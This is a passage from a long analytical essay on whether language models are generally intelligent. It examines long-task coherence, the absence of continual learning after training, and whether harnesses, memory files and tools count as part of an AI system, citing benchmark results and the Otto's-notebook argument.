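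Results from ordinary work are weaker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of METR's trend with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. For September 1, the projected length of task at which agents reach 80% success was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is smaller but still large when Naam compares the same models, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The projections also come from an index of benchmark scores, not from METR's own measurements.

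But these data don't fit the compounding argument either. OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. If errors compounded at a steady rate, an agent that succeeded 80% of the time at 12 minutes would succeed only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁵) at three hours, which is 15 times as long. The comparison is rough, but success falls far more slowly with length than LeCun's formula predicts. Agents fail at many short tasks, presumably because they lack a skill or some background knowledge, or because the task is impossible.

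How well models perform depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. METR reported a similar divide in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this divide to training, since developers can easily reward a model for a correct proof or a working program but not for a good choice of research direction. These results are the best support for the improved version of the compounding argument, though they show poor judgment more clearly than lost coherence.

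### How long people stay coherent

People seldom do long work without help. They keep calendars and ledgers, and colleagues point out what they have missed. Few shopkeepers could run a shop for a year without written records. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a dial for rare jumps of its pointer missed more of them after the first half hour. Watching a dial is a much narrower task than running a project, but Mackworth's result shows how quickly unaided attention fades.

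Models are also much weaker without notes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. The tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison with a work week is rough. People also lose most of their ability to do long calculations without paper, so the fair comparison is between people and models that can both take notes. Whether a model's notes count as part of the model is a separate dispute.

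Even with notes, people fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's testers sometimes gave up, handed in wrong answers or ran out of time. According to a contributor to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion, models' success rates used to fall more steeply with task length than these testers' did, but the difference had more or less disappeared by Claude 4.5. If that is right, long tasks are no longer especially hard for models, at least among software tasks with clear instructions. However, METR's testers were new to each task, and time horizons don't measure how much more someone knows after working on a project for years.

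### A limit that keeps moving

Defenders of language models can say that how long a model stays coherent is a matter of degree. If a model that works coherently for two hours isn't general and one that works for a month is, there must be a cutoff somewhere in between, and the concept of general intelligence doesn't determine where. A critic who raises the cutoff from a day to a week to a year as models improve is only reporting how far the models have progressed.

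Critics can reply that a standard can be principled without being precise. They can require a system to stay coherent for about as long as an ordinary person does with ordinary aids. People raise children and hold jobs for decades, and no agent has done anything comparable. This standard is fair for replacing a human worker but too strong for general intelligence, because people who abandon most of what they start, or whose attention wanders after ten minutes, are no less intelligent for it.

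General intelligence seems to require some minimum of coherence. A mind that lost its goal before it finished a sentence couldn't reason at all and would fail at nearly every kind of task. Most of us would say that advanced dementia damages a person's intelligence, not just their productivity. Today's leading models are well above this minimum. A modest loss of coherence mostly harms a model's work on long tasks and doesn't make its answers to short questions worse.

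Some recorded failures may not show a missing ability. Mona might not have reordered supplies if its software had kept a list of past orders, and Astra's low spending may have been a reasonable response to a product that nobody wanted. The sleeping agents' failure is harder to explain this way, since they had the time, the tools and a simple instruction.

LeCun's prediction has held up poorly on repair and stability. The 50% horizon rose from under two hours with o3 to about a week with Astra 17 months later, without the redesign he thought necessary. Loss of coherence is therefore a narrow shortfall that is shrinking quickly where developers can check the work. Critics would have a stronger case if models' horizons did not grow for years on work that nobody can check automatically, while ordinary people with a notebook kept doing that work.

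## No lasting memory and no learning after training

An agent can work coherently on a project for a week and start the next one no better at the job. People usually get better at a job by doing it, and some critics think this ability is the most important thing language models lack.

The complaint that models "can't remember" or "can't learn" can refer to three abilities. The first is recalling earlier sessions, such as the meeting at which a client rejected the blue logo. The second is storing a new fact permanently, the way most people know the capital of France without remembering when they learned it. The third is gaining a skill from experience, the way an editor who has worked on a show for a year knows which jokes its audience likes but may not be able to explain how.

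A person or system can remember past events without getting better at a skill. A piano student can remember every lesson and still play badly. A chatbot that saves notes about its users can recall a client's decision and still be no better at designing logos than it was at release.

### Why a standard model keeps nothing

A standard model has none of the three abilities by itself, because its weights don't change during use and its context is lost when the session ends.

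A model could keep learning if it were trained on each day's conversations, but this new training can destroy old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small neural network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it soon lost the ability to add one.

The cause is that a network uses the same weights for many things. Training reduces the error on the new material, L_new, by moving the weights a small step of size η. The error on the old material, L_old, then changes by about

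−η × (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

Here ∇ marks the direction in which an error rises fastest. The step reduces both errors if the two directions are similar, but raises the old error if they are opposed. Further training doesn't correct that rise because it no longer includes the old material. Developers avoid the problem in the original training by mixing all the subjects together, but doing the same for every new fact would mean repeating much of that training.

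Factories face a smaller version of this problem. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that help Bosch decide when machines need maintenance. Bosch's data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and the models had to learn each new one without getting worse at the others. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining from scratch is often infeasible at that volume. Continual learning methods, which are designed to add new knowledge without losing the old, cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. So forgetting is manageable in at least some narrow settings, though a chatbot has far more knowledge to retain than a maintenance model.

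Developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. Millions of people may use the same copy of a model, so a secret it learned from one user could come up in a conversation with another. Every change to the weights also makes the latest safety tests a little less informative.

### The zero for memory storage

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of 10 for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. Four of the points are for linking previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name, or a user and their preferences. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for exact recall.

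The evaluator presents some information, then opens a new session and asks about it after the AI has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. In one test, the AI reads a 3,000-word story and later answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. In another, it learns an arbitrary cipher by name and later has to encrypt a message when given the name again. In a third, a user asks it to always use the Oxford comma, and the evaluator checks a week later whether it still does without a reminder. Some of the tests are hard for people too, since few of us could list 90% of 20 words two days after seeing them once.

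The evaluator must also switch off external tools. With fixed weights and no tools, nothing from the first session can reach the second, so the zero could be predicted from how the models are built, without running the tests. The rule gives internet search as its example of a tool, so it is unclear whether the evaluator should also switch off a feature like ChatGPT's saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. There is a separate dispute over whether such notes count as the system's own memory.

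These tests measure recall and stored facts much better than they measure skill. The cipher test comes closest to measuring skill, but the AI only has to repeat a procedure that someone explained to it. A system could earn all 10 points without ever getting better at anything through practice.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also argue that developers have been hiding the weakness with "capability contortions", their phrase for using strengths in one area to cover for a weakness in another. Their main example is the use of very long contexts in place of memory. They say that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Astra's time horizon of about a work week suggests that the limit is further away than it looked in 2025, but people usually spend much longer than a week in a job.

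### A worker who restarts every morning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, has made the best-known case that the inability to keep learning is language models' decisive deficit. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than 100 hours trying to get models to help produce his show. They tidied transcripts, picked out clips and drafted passages of essays. He rated their work 5 out of 10, and it bothered him that it did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but he had no way to give a model feedback that would last.

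He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become, yet rewriting instructions is about all that a model's users can do to teach it.

We can estimate the size of the handicap from what is known about practice. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. If a person's speed at a job improves at the same rate, the time for the nth repetition is

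T₁ × n^(−0.32)

where T₁ is the time for the first. The hundredth repetition takes 23% as long as the first. A model that never improves but starts out twice as fast as the person would fall behind at the ninth repetition. One that starts out ten times as fast would stay ahead for about 1,300. So the lack of learning matters most in jobs where models have only a modest advantage to begin with, which seems to be true of editing a podcast. New releases also improve the model's starting point every few months, although they don't teach it what Patel's audience likes.

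Patel's essay is about replacing workers. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, though he also called one of the models a "baby general intelligence". By December he was tying models' inability to learn on the job to AGI itself. According to the post *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that AI companies were paying to train models in advance to use web browsers and Excel, which people can learn when they need them. He argued that either models would soon learn on the job, making this training pointless, or AGI was not imminent.

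Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so no amount of training in advance can cover everything, and an agent must keep updating its approximations. Sutton has a commercial interest in this claim because he founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, but he held similar views long before.

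Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Patel's essay that the difference is one of degree. In his view, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and developers could train a model in much the same way, using feedback from others and the model's own judgment of the results. Models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably, and they learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular job) would probably fix Patel's podcasting problem, but that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use product. He said that software engineering agents of the time mostly failed for reasons unrelated to learning on the job.

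If Greenblatt is right, training can make models better at learning on the job, just as it can make them more factual. The evidence from remedies tried so far is mixed.

### Longer contexts, notes and retrieval

The simplest remedy is to keep the earlier sessions in the context. Patel noticed that models improve within a session. After he rejected and rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one. But the context window eventually fills up, so a harness may compress the history into a summary. Patel found this brittle. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

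A second remedy is to let the model write notes to a file, which it can read and revise in later sessions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that this improved Claude Fable 5's performance at Slay the Spire, a card game, three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. We can't tell from this ratio how large either improvement was, but it suggests that stronger models make better use of their notes.

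A third method is retrieval, in which the harness stores many short records and, before each request, searches for the ones that seem most relevant and adds them to the context. The store can grow well beyond the size of the context window, but the model can't use a record that the search misses.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared these methods on six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names, and scores more if it needs fewer queries. An agent that learns what the tables contain can answer later questions faster. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. Other tasks include forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. The benchmark measures learning by running the same system with and without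 its history:

gain = (average score with history − average without) ÷ (best possible score − average without)

If a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the best possible score is 1, the gain is 25%. The table gives the figures for November 2026 from Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*. They differ somewhat from those in the original paper.

| What the system keeps | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
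|---|---|---|
| The full history | 19% | 24% |
| The history, with older parts compressed as it grows | 12% | 24% |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 16% | 18% |
| Short records, with the ten most relevant retrieved each time | 22% | – |
| A "playbook" updated after each problem | 8% | – |

No system captured more than about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The leaderboard only partly supports this conclusion because, with GPT-5.4, retrieval produced a larger gain than the full history but a lower total score.

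The way the systems failed is more worrying for defenders than the totals. They often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong, or kept using outdated information. In such cases the model had the evidence but didn't learn from it. The top system learned clearly on some tasks, such as the sales forecasts, and hardly at all on poker. But the models are several releases old, and there is no human baseline yet, so we don't know how much of the possible improvement an ordinary person would achieve.

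In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five newer agents in November on sequences of related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, and another started afresh every time. The researchers measured efficiency by averaging the agent's best score so far over the 30 minutes. A solution worth 80 points counts for 72 if the agent finds it after 3 minutes and 40 if it takes 15.

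Keeping the history raised efficiency for all five agents, by amounts ranging from 3 points for GPT-5.4 to 21 for Kimi K3. When the researchers repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, its efficiency gain varied by up to 7 points, which is more than the average gain for either GPT model. The larger gains are less likely to be due to chance.

Experience made the agents faster but did not improve their final results. A quarter of the way through, the agents with a history led by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to about 1 point, and only two of the five were still ahead. The time limit and the difficulty of the problems may have left little room for better final work. Still, Qin and colleagues also gave agents written insights from related tasks, and these changed how the agents began and searched but did not consistently improve the results. They conclude that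 retaining experience and using it well are separate capabilities.

### Updating the weights

None of these methods changes the weights, and neither benchmark tested a method that does. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that real long-term memory might be a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the weights to incorporate experience.

Researchers have made learning after training work on a small scale. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write study notes on a passage and then update its weights on those notes. When the model answered questions about the passage without seeing it, its accuracy rose from about 33% to 47%. But as the updates accumulated, the model did worse on passages it had studied earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

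Jessy Lin, Luke Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to reduce the forgetting directly in the same year. Their model had a large bank of memory slots and used only a few of them for any given text. To teach it a new fact, they updated only the slots that the fact activated strongly and that ordinary text rarely used. The model's score on general-knowledge questions then fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with a small add-on module, and 11% with the new method, which taught the model about as many new facts. They tested this on a small model and isolated facts. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from his own method, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* offers another approach for language models.

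At least one commercial product already learns between sessions. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, with new versions going out to users throughout the day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But it learns from millions of people at once, using one simple signal of success, and doesn't learn how each programmer works.

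Patel expected early versions like this. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In December he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that some company would probably release a form of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Another commenter on his June essay, who expected AI to speed up the research, gave even odds of this by the end of 2028. The commenter imagined developers adding a round of training on recent work every week and eventually every day. Nobody has yet published results showing a general-purpose model that learns a whole job in this way.

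### The patient who could not form new memories

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. The operation reduced the seizures, but Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could hold a conversation but would not remember it minutes later.

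The operation left his intelligence intact. Two years later he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, compared with 104 before the operation, but only 67 on a memory test. The average on both tests is 100. He could also still learn motor skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which most people find very awkward at first. He made fewer and fewer mistakes over three days, although he never remembered having tried it before.

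Molaison would have scored close to zero on the storage tests in *A Definition of AGI*. If general intelligence required passing them, he would have lost it in surgery, which hardly anyone who knew his case would say. His case is also the clearest evidence that recalling past sessions, storing facts and gaining skills are distinct abilities. He could still gain skills after the surgery but could no longer recall sessions or store new facts, whereas a chatbot with a file of notes can recall sessions but gains few skills.

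Critics can object that Molaison had already acquired his language, knowledge and ability to reason from 27 years of experience, and that the operation stopped this learning without undoing it. Defenders can answer that a language model also learned a great deal in training. This reply is reasonable, since both learned a lot and then stopped, and what they can do now doesn't depend on whether they learned in a school or a data center. But it won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Feser does about brain damage, that an injury can block an ability a person still has by nature, and that a machine has no such nature.

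The better objection is that Molaison never stopped learning, because he could still acquire skills. His case therefore shows that intelligence doesn't require lasting memory for facts and events, but it leaves open whether intelligence requires some kind of lasting learning. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. They could not reliably remember what had happened that day, yet they attended ordinary schools, learned to speak, read and write, and had a normal or nearly normal knowledge of facts. They learned much less from each day than other people do, but they did learn, so their cases leave the same question open.

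Molaison's life also supports Patel's view. He needed other people to look after him, and he could not have held a job that depended on knowing what had happened the week before.

### Part of intelligence, or of its usefulness?

Many definitions of general intelligence mention learning. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues cite an early one from the 2007 book by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin that brought "artificial general intelligence" into wide use. It includes the ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction. Chollet defines intelligence entirely in terms of learning. Greenblatt says people commonly treat how fast someone learns on the job as one aspect of their intelligence.

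But most of these definitions are about acquiring a skill and set no minimum time for keeping it. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games and used them well, then lost everything it had learned unless its notes survived. It would be odd to say that it never learned the rules, just as it would be odd to say that a student who crammed for an exam never learned the material because they had forgotten it by summer.

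Suppose two assistants do equally well on every task on their first day, including tasks that require them to learn something new by the afternoon, but one wakes up each morning with no memory of the day before. After a year, the other will be far better at the job, and any employer would prefer her. Yet neither was more intelligent on the first day, and the forgetful one is still as quick as ever. She just hasn't accumulated the benefits of her intelligence. In that sense, lasting memory is more a part of usefulness than of intelligence itself.

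Sutton would say that this example assumes too much, because nobody could do well on the first day in a world as large as ours without having learned continuously up to then. That is true of people, but less clearly true of language models, which acquire their knowledge differently and whose developers can replace them with better-informed versions. A frozen model falls further behind the world each month, but only gradually, and a search tool slows this down.

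### Applying the six tests

General intelligence requires some ability to learn, and current models can learn within a session. The case that general intelligence also requires keeping what one learns is weaker, for the reasons the two assistants illustrate.

By the parity test, Molaison is a clear counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires lasting memory of facts and events. A critic could instead require at least one of the three abilities, a requirement that he and nearly everyone else meet. But suppose the operation had also taken away his ability to learn motor skills. He would not have improved at tracing the star, but he could still have reasoned through a puzzle and scored 112 on an IQ test, so it is not obvious that he would have lost his intelligence.

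This deficit affects many kinds of work because experience helps in almost every job, but it matters little for tasks that can be finished in one session.

The competence test gives a mixed result. Some of the failure comes from harnesses that discard the history, and systems that keep it do learn something. But the agents that held on to refuted beliefs had access to the history, so a better harness alone won't fix that problem.

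The experiments with memory slots and Cursor's autocomplete model show that developers can update a language model's weights as people use it, without switching to a different kind of system. They don't show that this works for a whole job. The critics' case is strongest on how long the deficit has lasted. Scores on unfamiliar games and long tasks rose dramatically in 2026, but the agents that Qin and colleagues tested in November still had fixed weights, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

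Language models' lack of lasting memory is a narrow shortfall because it doesn't rule out general intelligence, but it limits their usefulness as workers more than their factual errors do. It would in principle disqualify only a system that also couldn't learn within a session, and the leading models now can.

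## Whether tools and stored notes count as part of the system

An agent can open its notes and report what a client decided last week, even though its weights stored nothing from the conversation. Whether the agent remembers the decision depends on whether the notes count as part of the system. Other deficits raise the same question, because search can supply facts a model never learned and a short program can do sums the model would get wrong.

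### Testing with the tools off

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to measure the abilities a system has, and not just the results it can get, so *A Definition of AGI* switches external tools off for its memory tests. It calls the usual substitutes for missing abilities "capability contortions", and its main examples are long contexts and search. Hendrycks and his co-authors think search hides the fact that models can't reliably recall what they learned in training and have no growing store of private experience. Looking things up makes up for poor recall but doesn't give a system experiences of its own. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

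There is a good case for testing models without tools. Psychologists don't let volunteers bring a phone to a memory test. Testing without tools also helps to predict failures, since a workaround helps only with the tasks it suits. A search engine, for example, can't find out why a client disliked the blue logo.

It is hard to say which parts of a system are workarounds, though. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that lets it reason at length before it answers. Writing out intermediate steps uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in answering at once. This sounds like a contortion, but the scheme allows it. Hendrycks and his co-authors would also accept their proposed weight-adjusting module as a form of long-term memory. A text file stores experience too, but a note helps only if the model reads and applies it, whereas the module could change how the model does everything. That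 difference matters a great deal for skills, such as editing to suit an audience, but much less for remembering that a user likes the Oxford comma.

### Testing the whole system

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test a system together with its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves. They add that human brains have modules too, and we don't test those one at a time to decide whether a person is intelligent.

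They admit that attributing intelligence to the whole system is awkward, because a model would then become more intelligent when someone improved its harness, as a person would when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system can search the web, a test of its memory for history measures only how well it searches. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

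That keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't make every test informative. If both sides have calculators, we learn almost nothing about either from an arithmetic test. For general intelligence as a whole, giving both sides their tools is more reasonable, and many people already do so. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts how AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) has proposed a similar test, in which a skilled professional and an AI each get a computer with a browser and video calls.

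The bare model may not have a score of its own. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. Every test needs a harness to decide what the model sees and when it stops, so every score measures the two together.

Harnesses also change scores on tests other than ARC-AGI-3. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) ran five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and found that a single model's score varied by up to 28 points depending on the harness. On the harder questions the most capable model gained the most, although the researcher had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness. On software tasks, however, *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that complex harnesses generally helped less as models improved. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

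A harness can also hide what the model contributes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares setups in which the harness makes every important decision with setups in which the model does. Scores are high when the harness makes the decisions, but differences between models appear only when the models make them. We can therefore learn little from a high score unless we know how much the harness did.

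### One model, two harnesses

The best-controlled experiment is ARC Prize's test of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, because it changed only the harness and kept the weights and the games the same.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It carries forward the visible notes the model chooses to write, but not the hidden reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing context. For Astra, it passes the hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long.

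ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
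| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Every Provider Adapter run cost less than every Standard run. Where Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter.

The bottom row suggests that preserving hidden reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If Astra did little or no hidden reasoning at that setting, there was little to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the conversation. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

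OpenAI had noticed the problem before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in the official harness in July. After each move the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result, which also advertises its programming interface, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra supports it.

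### Which number is the model's?

The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also rightly points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. But the distinction between the system and the product is weaker than it sounds because, as The Next Web acknowledges, the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on.

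ARC Prize publishes both numbers because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

The Provider Adapter is the fairer harness for comparing models with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move. The Standard harness does measure a real skill, which is knowing what to write down before you forget it. People with severe amnesia need that skill, but few others would stop counting as intelligent if they lacked it.

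The choice of number may not matter much for Astra. Using ARC Prize's gameplay records, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The hidden games are harder, so the average tester would probably do no better on them. If the estimate is about right, Astra's 62.7% is above the ordinary human level.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers were debating a version of this question long before language models existed. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

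Clark and Chalmers relied on what philosophers now call the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. To keep this principle from making the whole internet part of everyone's mind, they listed features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. He rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it, he can easily get at the information, and he trusts what he finds without checking. More tentatively, they added that each entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some time.

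Whether an agent consults its memory file as faithfully as Otto depends on the harness. Some harnesses load the file at the start of every session, which is at least as constant as Otto's habit. Others let the model decide when to search its notes, and it may not search them. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if the model uses the index rather than skipping it because it "already knows" the answer. Mona, the agent that ran the café in Stockholm, also did not meet this condition, because it had no record of old orders to consult.

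Agents can usually access their stored notes easily enough. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) sets a strict speed standard, under which a store inside the agent's own process (about 100 microseconds to access) can count as its memory but a store across a network (about 110 milliseconds) can't. Clark and Chalmers were more lenient. In their example, Lucy's memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, but they held that she still has her beliefs as long as she can retrieve them. They would hesitate only if retrieval were a struggle with mixed results. An agent whose search often misses the relevant note seems to be in that position, so unreliable retrieval is a more serious problem than slow retrieval.

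The agents that Asawa and colleagues tested met the requirement of trust too well, since they often held on to refuted beliefs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a related problem, that sensible people who rely on language models shouldn't accept the output automatically. It prefers the looser idea of an "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019 and which doesn't require automatic trust. Dropping that requirement seems right for memory files too. People sometimes doubt their own memories, and an agent that checked a suspicious note would have a better memory as a result.

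A note the model wrote itself roughly meets the last requirement, if we leave aside whether models accept anything consciously. A summary the harness compiled may not, and an instruction a developer added to the file certainly doesn't.

By these standards, a memory file that the model writes and the harness loads every session is about as good a candidate for part of the system as Otto's notebook is for part of his mind. The case is stronger for the "second wave" of theorists described in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), who think a tool need only complement the brain, not do the same job. On their view, a file needn't work like weights to be part of the system.

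Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, rejects the conclusion about Otto. She argues that the notebook influences what he does only through the thought he has when he reads it, and that the same is true of beliefs stored in his brain. She concludes that only present thoughts are strictly part of the mind. If her argument carries over to models, it doesn't support a critic who counts a model's weights as part of the system but not its notes, because a fact stored in the weights and a fact stored in a file have the same status, and neither matters until the model uses it.

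Her best objection imagines a woman called Elsa, whose mind is controlled by an evil demon. The demon is always present and puts beliefs directly into Elsa's mind, and she cannot doubt them. If she once agreed to this, the demon arguably meets all four requirements, yet we would hardly call it part of her mind. A harness can be like this demon. Suppose an engineer wrote the solution to each game into Astra's notes. Astra would consult the notes constantly, reach them easily and rely on them without checking. It would win every game, but we wouldn't say it had learned to play. Clark and Chalmers's requirements cover how a system uses stored information, but not who worked that information out.

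### A middle rule

A better rule would count as part of a system whatever is built into it or whatever it finds and uses without help, and exclude whatever a person has to design for each new task. General intelligence is supposed to cover tasks nobody prepared for, so if people must redesign the software for each task, some of the generality belongs to them. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) starts from the same idea. According to Noqta, Chollet draws a similar line for ARC-AGI-3, prohibiting harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but permitting general settings available to every user.

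| What helps the model | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning kept between requests | Yes | It is a general feature, which OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT |
| A memory file the agent writes and rereads | Yes | Nobody chooses the notes for it |
| Web search | Yes, except when testing recall | The agent decides what to look up |
| The programs Astra wrote for a maze game | Yes | Astra designed them during the game |
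| The harness that took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game | No | It did nothing for the model on another game |
| Notes in which an engineer has written the solution | No | The engineer solved the problem |

We can count a tool as part of a system without crediting the system with everything the tool contains. Someone who looks up a birthday shows that they can find it, not that they remember it. Similarly, a calculator lets a person do more without making them more intelligent, although knowing when to use one takes some intelligence.

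Zeng and colleagues' program-writing harness is a harder case. Nobody redesigned it for each game, so a literal reading of the rule would count it as part of the system. But people chose its strategy, which suits small, predictable games. The harness would be more convincing as part of a general system if it also helped with unrelated work, such as learning a new job.

Under the rule, a harness counts as part of the system if the model built it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* gave models a basic coding setup and had each one build a complete harness, play five ARC-AGI-3 games with it and revise it twice. Scores across 27 such attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Models improved more on the practice games than on new ones, and systems that people had steered still did better. So models can sometimes build an effective harness for themselves, but not yet reliably.

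*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tried a more automatic method, in which an agent revises its memory as it plays and, in one version, also revises its skills and tools. The agents started every game with the same prompt, tools and settings, and the revisions clearly helped. People designed the revision process, but they also designed the training process, and few people think that disqualifies what a model learned in training.

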